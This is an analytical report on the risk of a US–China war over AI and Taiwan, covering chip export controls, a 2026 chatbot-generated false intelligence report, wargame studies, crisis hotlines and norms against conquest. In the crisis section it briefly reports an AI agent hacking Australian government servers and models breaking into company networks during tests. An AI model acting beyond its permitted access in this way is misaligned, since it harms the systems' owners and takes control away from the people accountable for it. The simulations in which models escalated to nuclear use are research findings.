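The usual historical warning about export controls is the American oil embargo on Japan. In 1941 Japan had been fighting in China for four years and was buying about 80 percent of its oil from the United States. That July its troops moved into southern Indochina, where they could threaten British and Dutch colonies. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. He seems to have intended to let some oil through, but the officials in charge released no money to pay for it. Britain and the Dutch East Indies also cut off trade.

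Japan had enough oil in storage for perhaps two years, and less if it fought. In October the head of the naval staff, Osami Nagano, complained that the navy was burning 400 tons an hour and demanded a quick decision. Japan could resume importing oil by withdrawing from Indochina and probably from China, or it could seize the Dutch oil fields. Its leaders saw withdrawal as a humiliating defeat. They expected seizing the oil fields to bring the United States into the war, so they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on December 7, a little over four months after the freeze.

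Japan already feared falling behind the United States militarily, and the embargo limited how long it could wait to act. The Japanese fleet was about 70 percent as strong as the American one in 1941, and naval planners expected the ratio to fall to about 30 percent by 1944 because of American shipbuilding. Many Japanese leaders doubted they could win a long war, but they thought their chances would only get worse. This is close to preventive war in Fearon's model, except that American policy made waiting even less attractive.

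Chip controls don't create the same kind of deadline, because an AI chip keeps working for years after the last delivery, while a navy uses up its oil. China also makes its own chips, and its ships and aircraft don't need the newest ones to operate. Washington introduced the controls gradually and has sometimes relaxed them, and more than four years have passed since they began without a war.

Conquering Taiwan would also do less to solve China's chip shortage than conquering the Dutch East Indies did to solve Japan's oil shortage. The Dutch damaged their oil wells before they surrendered, but Japanese engineers got many of them working again. China couldn't repair damaged TSMC plants without foreign suppliers. China would also face a nuclear-armed United States, which Japan did not in 1941.

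The comparison is still useful as an example of mistaken American expectations. Many officials in Washington thought economic pressure would restrain Japan, because a war against a much richer country would be irrational. They paid too little attention to how Japan's leaders saw the alternative. Chip controls would be more like the oil embargo if Chinese leaders became convinced that AI would soon decide which country dominated the other, and the controls grew tight enough to keep China from competing in AI at all.

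### Whether reshoring would help

If the United States made its own advanced chips, China would gain less by cutting off Taiwan. Washington would also have less reason to defend the island, a prospect that worries many Taiwanese but that some Americans would see as an advantage. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* against letting Taiwan's chips draw the United States into a war.

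A US–China war over Taiwan requires both a Chinese attack and an American decision to fight, and reshoring chip production could make the first more likely and the second less likely. For illustration, if there were a 20 percent chance of an invasion and a 60 percent chance that the United States would fight in response, the chance of a US–China war would be 12 percent. If reshoring cut the chance of an American response to 40 percent, and China noticed and became 30 percent likely to invade, the chance of war between the two powers would still be 12 percent, though the people of Taiwan would be worse off.

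The United States has other reasons to defend Taiwan, including its alliances with Japan and the Philippines. It had some of those reasons in the 1950s, long before TSMC existed. Reshoring would therefore probably reduce American willingness to defend Taiwan by less than the example assumes. The years before the new plants are ready could be more dangerous, because China might want to use its hold over American chip supplies before losing it.

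### The position in late 2026

The United States has both loosened and tightened its export policy this year. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Officials now judge each application separately. According to the Federal Register, the rule limits a company's shipments of a chip to China to half of what it ships to American users, and bars sales that take factory capacity away from chips for the United States. Because TSMC makes the H200, any sales under the rule again give China a small stake in keeping Taiwan's plants open.

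Other rules have become stricter. In May the bureau clarified that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even those outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). On November 16 it restricted sales to data centres abroad that Chinese companies might rent. Johnson (2026) reports that sellers now also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Beijing would find it hard to tell from all these changes whether its access to American chips will grow or shrink.

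China's military pressure on Taiwan remains high, though it has fallen by some measures. Taiwan counted 294 Chinese military flights near the island in November, the most in any month of 2026 but 27 percent fewer than in November 2025, according to Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*. Chinese naval vessels averaged nearly eight a day, also the highest monthly figure of the year.

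AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) quotes an unnamed Taiwanese security official as saying that China gathered more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in early November and practised attacks on cities. China didn't announce the exercise. On November 12 Xi gave a speech calling for peaceful reunification without mentioning force. Unannounced exercises on this scale make it harder to tell practice from preparation for an attack, but there is no sign that AI has affected their timing.

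A week later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and warned of "great turbulence" if the United States mishandled Taiwan. According to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026), Trump is still holding up a $14 billion arms package that he has called a possible "negotiating chip". Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) cites a report by China's state news agency that Trump told Xi the United States doesn't support Taiwanese independence. That is a long-standing American position, but Beijing would prefer the stronger statement that Washington opposes independence.

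American support continues in other ways. ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026) reports that an earlier $11 billion package is going ahead and that Taiwan has received its first new F-16 fighters. Some delays occur because production is limited and American forces have been using the same missiles in the Iran war. In polls over the past five years, about half of Taiwanese people thought the United States would send troops if China invaded.

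Beijing has to make the same guess with much more at stake. If Chinese leaders take the delayed arms sales as a sign that Washington has lost interest, they could be badly wrong, because the American AI industry needs Taiwan more than ever.

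## False alarms, military AI and crisis communication

A misreading of a rival's intentions toward Taiwan could develop over years, but a military can also blunder within hours by acting on a false report. In the spring of 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot error.

### The Chinese ship

During the United States' war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military. It placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

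An analyst at US Special Operations Command had written the report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. It isn't clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system. Officials examined the report closely only shortly before the planned operation, which they called off after finding the error.

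CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), rests on four anonymous sources. All four described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and a third source said military planes were in the air. Only one source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't judge how bad the chatbot's mistake was.

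Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". That is true only in the sense that any clash between nuclear powers could lead to extinction. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such ingredients. Beijing was furious and Washington refused to apologise, but neither used force. Boarding a ship at sea with armed troops during a war would have been riskier.

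Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mistaken boarding had a 20 percent chance of killing Chinese sailors, that Beijing would respond to such deaths with force 10 percent of the time, and that war would follow in 10 percent of those cases. One boarding would then carry a 0.2 percent chance of war, which hardly changes a risk of 5 to 15 percent over ten years. Ten a year would add about 2 percentage points annually, or roughly 18 over the decade, which is more than the whole estimate. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how often the military makes such mistakes.

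Competition with China may have helped push the Pentagon into relying on chatbots too early, so a war resulting from that reliance could have counted as a war over AI. According to CNN, officials say the United States must not fall behind in adopting military AI in case it has to fight China. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" to its adoption. Schuler (2026) adds in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the military has no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

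### How AI can mislead in a crisis

In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish two ways AI could affect a decision to go to war. An automated defence system could use force itself, for example in response to a cyberattack, or an AI adviser could give people information and recommendations. The ship incident was of the second kind, and people made every decision.

Language models generate likely text, which is sometimes false, and people tend to trust it too much. This is called automation bias. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an algorithm or a person. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to defer to it. Those who knew nothing were slightly wary of it, and those who knew a lot were more balanced. The participants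 were members of the public, so trained officers might do better, but an analyst who has just started using a chatbot at work probably knows a little about AI, like the participants who deferred most.

The ship report was harder to doubt because it looked like any other intelligence report, and its readers couldn't see that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Having more reports also makes checking harder. Analysts who write 1,000 reports with a 2 percent error rate produce 20 false ones. If AI helps them write 10,000 and halves the error rate, they produce 100.

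Leaders can also trust information too little. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned in August that deception using simple AI tools is undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In a crisis, a president might dismiss a genuine video showing that a collision was an accident.

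People make serious errors without AI. An American missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. Investigators found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that military databases weren't connected, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports. Software that reliably brought such notes to a commander's attention would save lives.

AI could shorten or lengthen the time for decisions. A ballistic missile from China would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and a system that sorted the warning data in seconds would leave the president more time to think. But if each side expects the other to act at machine speed, it may let its own systems act faster. In the ship incident, though, there was probably time to check the report before anyone put planes in the air, because a cargo ship covers only a few hundred miles a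 day.

An AI agent acting on its own could also cause a crisis. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers in June. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert argues that the incident raised the prospect, for the first time, of AI carrying out hostile acts without a political decision. Biddle notes that OpenAI and Anthropic models have also broken into companies' networks during tests.

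Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington, but China would have more. In March, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power grids (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing could easily see the break-in as preparation for war. Washington might honestly deny involvement before the company knew what its agent had done.

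### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behave when they play national leaders. The models ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns, in games that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, even in games that began without a crisis. Nuclear strikes were rare, and most came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

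The same year, for *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional US–China crisis over Taiwan, then had OpenAI models simulate the players. The models' overall choices were fairly similar to the experts', but they differed on particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they did. A model whose choices don't depend on a leader's personality is a poor guide to what Xi or Trump would do.

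In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven language models on 400 expert-written scenarios for the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to recommend milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If both governments took such advice, the United States would be acting on more aggressive recommendations than China.

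*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers. Each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever chose to concede anything, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying if leaders would mainly use AI for advice in fast crises.

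The 20 out of 21 result is a poor forecast of what would happen in a real crisis. The models may have treated the exercise as a game to win, since nobody would die, and the ladder of actions included nuclear weapons every turn. Payne had no human players for comparison, and people in wargames also use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders have. Newer models have replaced all three and may behave differently. Most importantly, no government is known to let a language model choose its military actions. The experiments are better evidence about the advice a model might give. A leader who asks one for options in a crisis shouldn't assume that it shares the human reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

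### Whether wars start by accident

Some scholars think the worry about accidental war is exaggerated. In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that no war is truly accidental. Governments choose to fight, usually because each side expects to do well, but they fail to foresee how long and bloody the war will be. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg similarly argues in *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) that leaders who don't want a war can usually contain an accident. In his earlier wargames, players retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, so some automation might make accidents easier to contain.

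On this view, AI is more dangerous as a source of overconfidence than of false alarms. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often attack because they believe a new technology will bring a quick victory. Its examples include Germany in 1914, which trusted its railways, and the United States in 2003, which hoped precision weapons would make the invasion of Iraq easy. An AI system that predicted Beijing could take Taiwan in a week could do more harm than one that misread a cargo manifest.

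Nuclear false alarms are a hard test of Blainey's claim, because leaders would have had only minutes to decide.

| Date | What the warning system showed | Cause | Why nobody launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | Test data in the live system | Satellites and radars showed nothing |
| June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty computer chip | The numbers made no sense, and other sensors showed nothing |
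| September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected off clouds | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that an attack would be so small |
| January 1995 | A missile rising off Norway | A scientific rocket | Russian crews saw that it was heading away |

A US Senate report counted 147 false alarms in the 18 months to mid-1980 that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. None led to a launch. This supports Blainey and Lin-Greenberg, but at the usual 95 percent confidence level it is compatible with a launch risk of up to 2 percent per alarm.

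Most of those alarms also came at calm moments, when officers had good reason to expect a mistake. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and always detects a real attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, there is a 0.1 percent chance that an alarm is real. If a crisis has raised the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is real rises to 50 percent. A government that already feared an American AI breakthrough, or a strike on its data centres, would be closer to the second case.

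Two deadly accidents between the United States and China, both resolved through diplomacy, also support Lin-Greenberg. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had the wrong location for its target. In 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, whose pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. Michigan Public (2023) reported that in October 2023 a Chinese fighter flew within 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber at night, and that the US military thought the pilot hadn't realised how close the planes were.

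Two cases are awkward for the sceptics, though. In 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship *Maine* in Havana, killing more than 260 men. Many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war within ten weeks, but a later US Navy study found that the cause was probably an accidental fire on board. In August 1964 American destroyers reported a North Vietnamese attack that never happened, and Congress authorised the use of force three days later. Many American leaders were already willing to fight in both cases, as Blainey could reply, but a false report can still push a government into war when it is leaning that way. A mistake like the one about the Chinese ship would be far more dangerous during a blockade of Taiwan.

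### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification, but it is easy to keep because neither side has an obvious reason to hand that decision to a machine. It also covers very little, since a president who ordered a nuclear strike because of a false AI-written report would be complying with it.

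Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Before the September meeting in Washington, officials discussed AI during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

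The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. By November 17 neither question had a public answer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

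### The record of hotlines

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Middle East war of June 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to investigate, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think they were attacking.

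The record between Washington and Beijing is much worse. They have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a defence hotline since 2008, but China has often refused to talk during crises. After the Belgrade bombing, President Jiang Zemin didn't take President Clinton's call for about a week. After the 2001 collision, American diplomats couldn't reach the right officials for hours. In August 2022 China suspended several military channels to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two presidents didn't agree to resume military talks until November 2023, after the near-collision with the B-52.

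Beijing has reasons for refusing to talk in a crisis, and more communications equipment won't change them. Chinese officials may need approval from the top before they say anything, and some Chinese officers argue that crisis channels mainly make the United States more comfortable operating close to China's coast. Refusing to talk is also a way to show anger.

An added difficulty with an AI incident channel is that the government with the most useful information may have to admit that a company it is supposed to supervise has lost control of a model. That government would also have to find out in time. The Australian breach became public only about three months after it happened. But China might find a warning about a runaway AI agent easier to accept than a call about American spy planes, since the warning doesn't require either side to give way on Taiwan or the South China Sea.

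*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. During the Cold War, American and Soviet operators sent each other test messages every hour, so both sides knew the line worked and someone was there to answer. Regular tests of the AI channel would take little effort, and a missed reply would reveal a problem before lives depended on the channel.

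## Norms against war and conquest

Crisis channels help only governments that want to avoid a war. A government may want to avoid one because it thinks attacking another country is wrong, or because it expects other countries to punish an attack.

A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour. A taboo is stronger. Schwartz (2024) describes it as an unconditional ban on something so repugnant that people don't even consider doing it. Four norms bear on a war over AI:

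- Against aggressive war: a state shouldn't attack another that hasn't attacked it.
- Against taking territory: a state shouldn't keep land it seizes by force.
- Against using nuclear weapons: a state shouldn't use them even when they would help it win.
- Against preventive attack: a state shouldn't attack another because of what it might do once it is stronger.

A government can break some of these norms and respect others. The United States invaded Iraq preventively in 2003 but annexed nothing. Russia has annexed parts of Ukraine but hasn't used nuclear weapons there.

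Taiwan is an awkward case for the norm against conquest. Most governments don't recognise it as a state, and Beijing would call an invasion an internal matter. Many lawyers answer that the ban on force also protects a territory that has governed itself behind a stable boundary for decades. Even so, Beijing could justify an invasion more easily than most invaders could.

### The law on attacking first

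Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The United States and China can each veto Security Council decisions, so neither could get permission to attack the other.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state has to wait until it is attacked before using force in self-defence. On the strict reading of Article 51, it does. Supporters of anticipatory self-defence cite an incident from 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that self-defence required a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Webster's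 standard would permit some preemptive attacks but no preventive ones.

In 1981 the United States joined a unanimous Security Council vote condemning Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor. Yet in its 2002 security strategy, it said it might act even if the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. A UN panel took a narrower view in 2004, accepting the right to act against an imminent attack but saying that states worried about more distant dangers should go to the Security Council.

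### The case that norms restrain states

In *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989), the political scientist John Mueller argued that war between developed countries was disappearing, as duelling and slavery had. People once thought of war as natural and even noble, and the First World War convinced most Europeans that it was neither. Mueller blames the Second World War in Europe largely on Hitler, and thinks the memory of that war would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons.

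Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro give law a larger role in *The Internationalists* (2017). Before 1928, a state could legally go to war to settle a grievance and keep what it conquered. In that year's Kellogg–Briand Pact, governments renounced war as an instrument of policy. Hathaway and Shapiro counted conquests before the pact and after the world had stabilized following the Second World War.

| | 1816–1928 | After 1948 |
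|---|---|---|
| Conquests | One every ten months | One every four years |
| Territory taken per year | About 114,000 square miles | About 5,800 square miles |
| An average state's chance of losing territory in a year | 1.33% | 0.17% |

At the earlier rate, an average state would lose territory about once every 75 years, and at the later rate about once every 590 years. Hathaway and Shapiro also found that the victors of 1945 returned most of the land states had seized since 1928, but not land seized earlier. This suggests the pact made a difference, although the Soviet Union kept much of what it took.

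The political scientist Dan Altman objected in 2020 that older datasets had missed many small conquests. Attempts to conquer whole states have almost stopped, but governments still seize small areas and then try to avoid a war over them. China could do this by taking one of the lightly defended islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast.

In 1999, Nina Tannenwald made the best-known case that there is a taboo against using nuclear weapons. The United States avoided using them even against enemies that had none, such as North Vietnam. American officials seriously considered using them in the Korean War but hardly at all in the 1991 Gulf War, which fits a norm that grew stronger over time. Schwartz says supporters of this view expect the norm to restrain leaders through their consciences and opinion at home and abroad.

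### Rival explanations of the peace

Nuclear deterrence, trade and American power could each explain much of the same peace. Researchers can test these explanations because they predict peace in different places.

| Explanation | Where peace should be strongest | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Everywhere, including among weak states | Iraq in 2003, Ukraine in 2022 |
| Nuclear deterrence | Between states that can retaliate with nuclear weapons | Conquest also fell among states without them |
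| Trade | Between close trading partners | The United States and Soviet Union traded little and never went to war |
| American power | Where Washington would defend the victim | African borders have changed little, with few American guarantees |

In 1964 African governments agreed to keep the borders they had inherited from the colonial powers, and few have tried to conquer a neighbour since. A norm against conquest explains this well, because these governments had no nuclear weapons, traded little with one another and couldn't count on American protection. But many of them also had armies too weak to conquer much, and feared that changing one border would invite challenges to their own.

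Government archives offer another kind of evidence. If norms matter, the archives should contain cases where officials rejected an attack as wrong even though they thought it would work. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy argued against a surprise air strike by comparing it to Pearl Harbor, and President Kennedy chose a blockade. But the president also feared Soviet retaliation, and the air force couldn't promise to destroy every missile. Officials often have several good reasons for restraint, so even complete records may not show which one was decisive.

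Deterrence is probably the main thing preventing war between the United States and China, since neither government needs a moral objection to avoid a war that could destroy its own cities. Norms would matter more for smaller attacks that a government thought it could get away with. They would also matter more if AI weakened deterrence. In that case, LawAI expects governments to take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

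### What people say they would support

Surveys can test whether the public treats an attack as unthinkable. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria. Only about a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to work as a conventional one, but about half did when it was twice as likely to work.

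In 2015, Sagan and Valentino surveyed a representative sample of Americans about an imagined war with Iran. Respondents chose between continuing a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, according to *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* (Sagan and colleagues, 2020). About 60 percent supported the bombing when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and almost as many did when it would kill two million, Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017). Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more willing to use nuclear weapons, according to Stanford News (2017).

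Later studies found much the same elsewhere. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino 2022) repeated the work in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that support did fall as civilian deaths rose. *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (Schwartz 2024) reports three experiments in the United States and one in India, in which between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear strikes even by foreign countries. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Americans were as willing to support a nuclear attack on Iran by Israel as one by the United States, but less willing when the attacker wasn't a friendly country.

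China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and some scholars have expected its Confucian traditions to make the taboo against nuclear use especially strong there. Foreign Policy's *China’s Nuclear Taboo Isn’t as Strong as It Seems* reports research that casts doubt on that expectation. Schwartz also lists China among the countries where about half the public or more would support using nuclear weapons if it saved their soldiers' lives or made an attack more effective.

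These results rule out an absolute taboo among the public, but they exaggerate how likely nuclear war is. None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In a study that Schwartz cites, Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after a nuclear threat. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* reports that details of what a bomb does to people also reduce support, and that people with military experience approved less of nuclear strikes and more of conventional ones. *Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that theoretical problems in this research make it a weak guide to the past or future use of nuclear weapons. Since February 2026 the United States has fought a war with Iran without using nuclear weapons, though the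 circumstances differed from those in the survey.

A conventional strike on a weapons programme is closer to the AI case. In 2010 Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked 1,273 Americans and 762 Britons about attacking a country that was about to build its first nuclear weapon. About 53 percent of Americans supported the attack if the country was a dictatorship, and 42 percent if it was a democracy. The British figures were 34 and 21 percent. An American president who wanted to strike a Chinese AI project could probably find a lot of public support at the start. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a data centre as the target, and support would presumably be lower if the rival could retaliate.

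### Whether the norms are eroding

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the largest attempt at conquest in Europe since 1945. If it succeeds, other countries may become more willing to try something similar. *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* (Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang, 2024) tested whether news of the invasion changed Chinese public support for using force against Taiwan. It surveyed 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 a year later. Some read a Chinese news report about the invasion, and others read one about a festival. Further groups also read about Western sanctions on Russia or Western military help for Ukraine. The table gives the difference in support from the festival group on a five-point scale.

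| What people read about | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The invasion | +0.20 | +0.18 |
| The invasion and Western economic measures | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| The invasion and Western military measures | +0.03 | +0.07 |

Reading about the invasion raised the share who supported force by about eight percentage points in both years. With the military measures added, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. People who read about the invasion became more confident that force would succeed and more doubtful that a peaceful settlement was possible. Some also came to see force as more moral, but Aksoy and colleagues found no sign that views about legality contributed to the effect.

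The effect is modest, and people answered right after reading, so it may not last. Support for force in the festival group was just under half in 2022 and about 57 percent in 2023, but the question had changed, so this isn't evidence of a trend. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) questioned 2,506 people for *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* between October 2025 and January 2026 and compared them with a smaller group from the previous summer. Feelings towards Taiwan had warmed slightly, but opposition to using force had fallen.

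Russian opinion on nuclear weapons hasn't shifted in the same way. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a survey experiment that found views on using them against NATO had stayed stable despite the war and the Kremlin's nuclear threats.

The behaviour of the United States may matter more, because the country did so much to build and enforce these rules. In January 2025 President Trump refused to rule out using force to get Greenland, though a year later he said he wouldn't use it. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and seized Venezuela's president. The United States also bombed Iran in 2025 and went to war with it in 2026, although Iran had no nuclear weapon.

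Defenders of the norms reply that violators still make excuses and face consequences. Russia claimed self-defence under Article 51 when it invaded Ukraine. The United States told the Security Council in 2025 that it had bombed Iran in defence of Israel, and it called the Caracas raid law enforcement. The International Court of Justice reasoned in 1986 that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it. Russia also lost access to about $300 billion of its reserves, and hardly any government recognises its annexations.

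The penalty for conquest may be shrinking, however. In March 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2025, only 93 supported a similar resolution, and the United States voted against it. Governments can also interpret the exceptions to a rule so broadly that it forbids very little. If bombing a country that has no nuclear weapon counts as self-defence, a government could claim that bombing a data centre does too.

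Counting conquests won't soon show whether the norms have weakened. At Hathaway and Shapiro's rate of one every four years, about 2.6 would occur in a decade, and the chance of five or more by luck alone is about 12 percent. The rate could double, and a decade of data might not distinguish the change from chance. For now, the votes and excuses are better evidence, and they suggest that the norm against preventive attack, always the weakest of the four, has eroded the most.

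### How the norms would apply to an AI project

A strike on an AI project would be harder to justify than the strikes on Iraq and Iran. Iraq and Iran had both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to build nuclear weapons, so an attacker could at least accuse them of cheating. No treaty forbids building AGI. Training a model isn't an armed attack, and it would justify a strike under Webster's test only if the owner was about to use the model in one.

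The law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight, sets further limits. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains how it applies to Iran's strikes in the Gulf. A building is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs military AI meets this test. A centre that only trained a model the armed forces later deployed does not, unless they still use the centre or plan to. If in doubt, the attacker has to treat the building as civilian. Iranian media said the strikes aimed to identify the centres' military role, but an attacker has to establish that role before striking.

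Lawyers disagree about whether those attacks were legal. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. Just Security is more cautious because outsiders don't know whether any army was using the sites. It concludes that the strikes were unlawful if no army was using the sites or was almost certain to use them. The cautious view seems better until more facts come out.

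Military and civilian work often runs on the same machines. The Intercept (2026) reports that Google says even Top Secret work can run in its ordinary managed data centres, and contrasts this with American nuclear missiles, which are kept in thinly populated parts of the Midwest. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds that shared cloud systems make it harder to separate military targets from civilian ones.

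Just Security describes two views on whether an attacker must weigh damage to civilian servers in a data centre that the military also uses. The United States and Israel hold that if part of an indivisible building is a military target, the whole building is, and the attacker needn't count damage to the civilian servers inside. The Red Cross holds that the attacker must count it. The Pentagon buys computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, so China could use the American view to defend an attack on a commercial data centre in Virginia that did a little military work.

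Fear of domination could still override these norms. In 1996 the International Court of Justice couldn't decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. The norm against war is strong enough to make a preventive strike embarrassing, but it isn't a taboo. If it were, CNAS would probably not have suggested that Washington rehearse deciding when to stop a Chinese AGI.

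The earlier bargaining example shows where a norm might make a difference. The declining state would accept losses of up to 1.4 if the shift in power had a 20 percent chance of happening, and up to 4 if it were certain. Suppose a limited strike would bring it losses of 1 from damage and retaliation, and another 1 from sanctions and lost allies because it had broken the norm. At a 20 percent chance, the total of 2 would be enough to prevent the attack, but the damage and retaliation alone would not. A state certain of the shift would attack anyway. So the norm is most useful against attacks based on suspicion, which are also the ones most likely to be mistakes.

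### Proposals for a norm against attacking AI facilities

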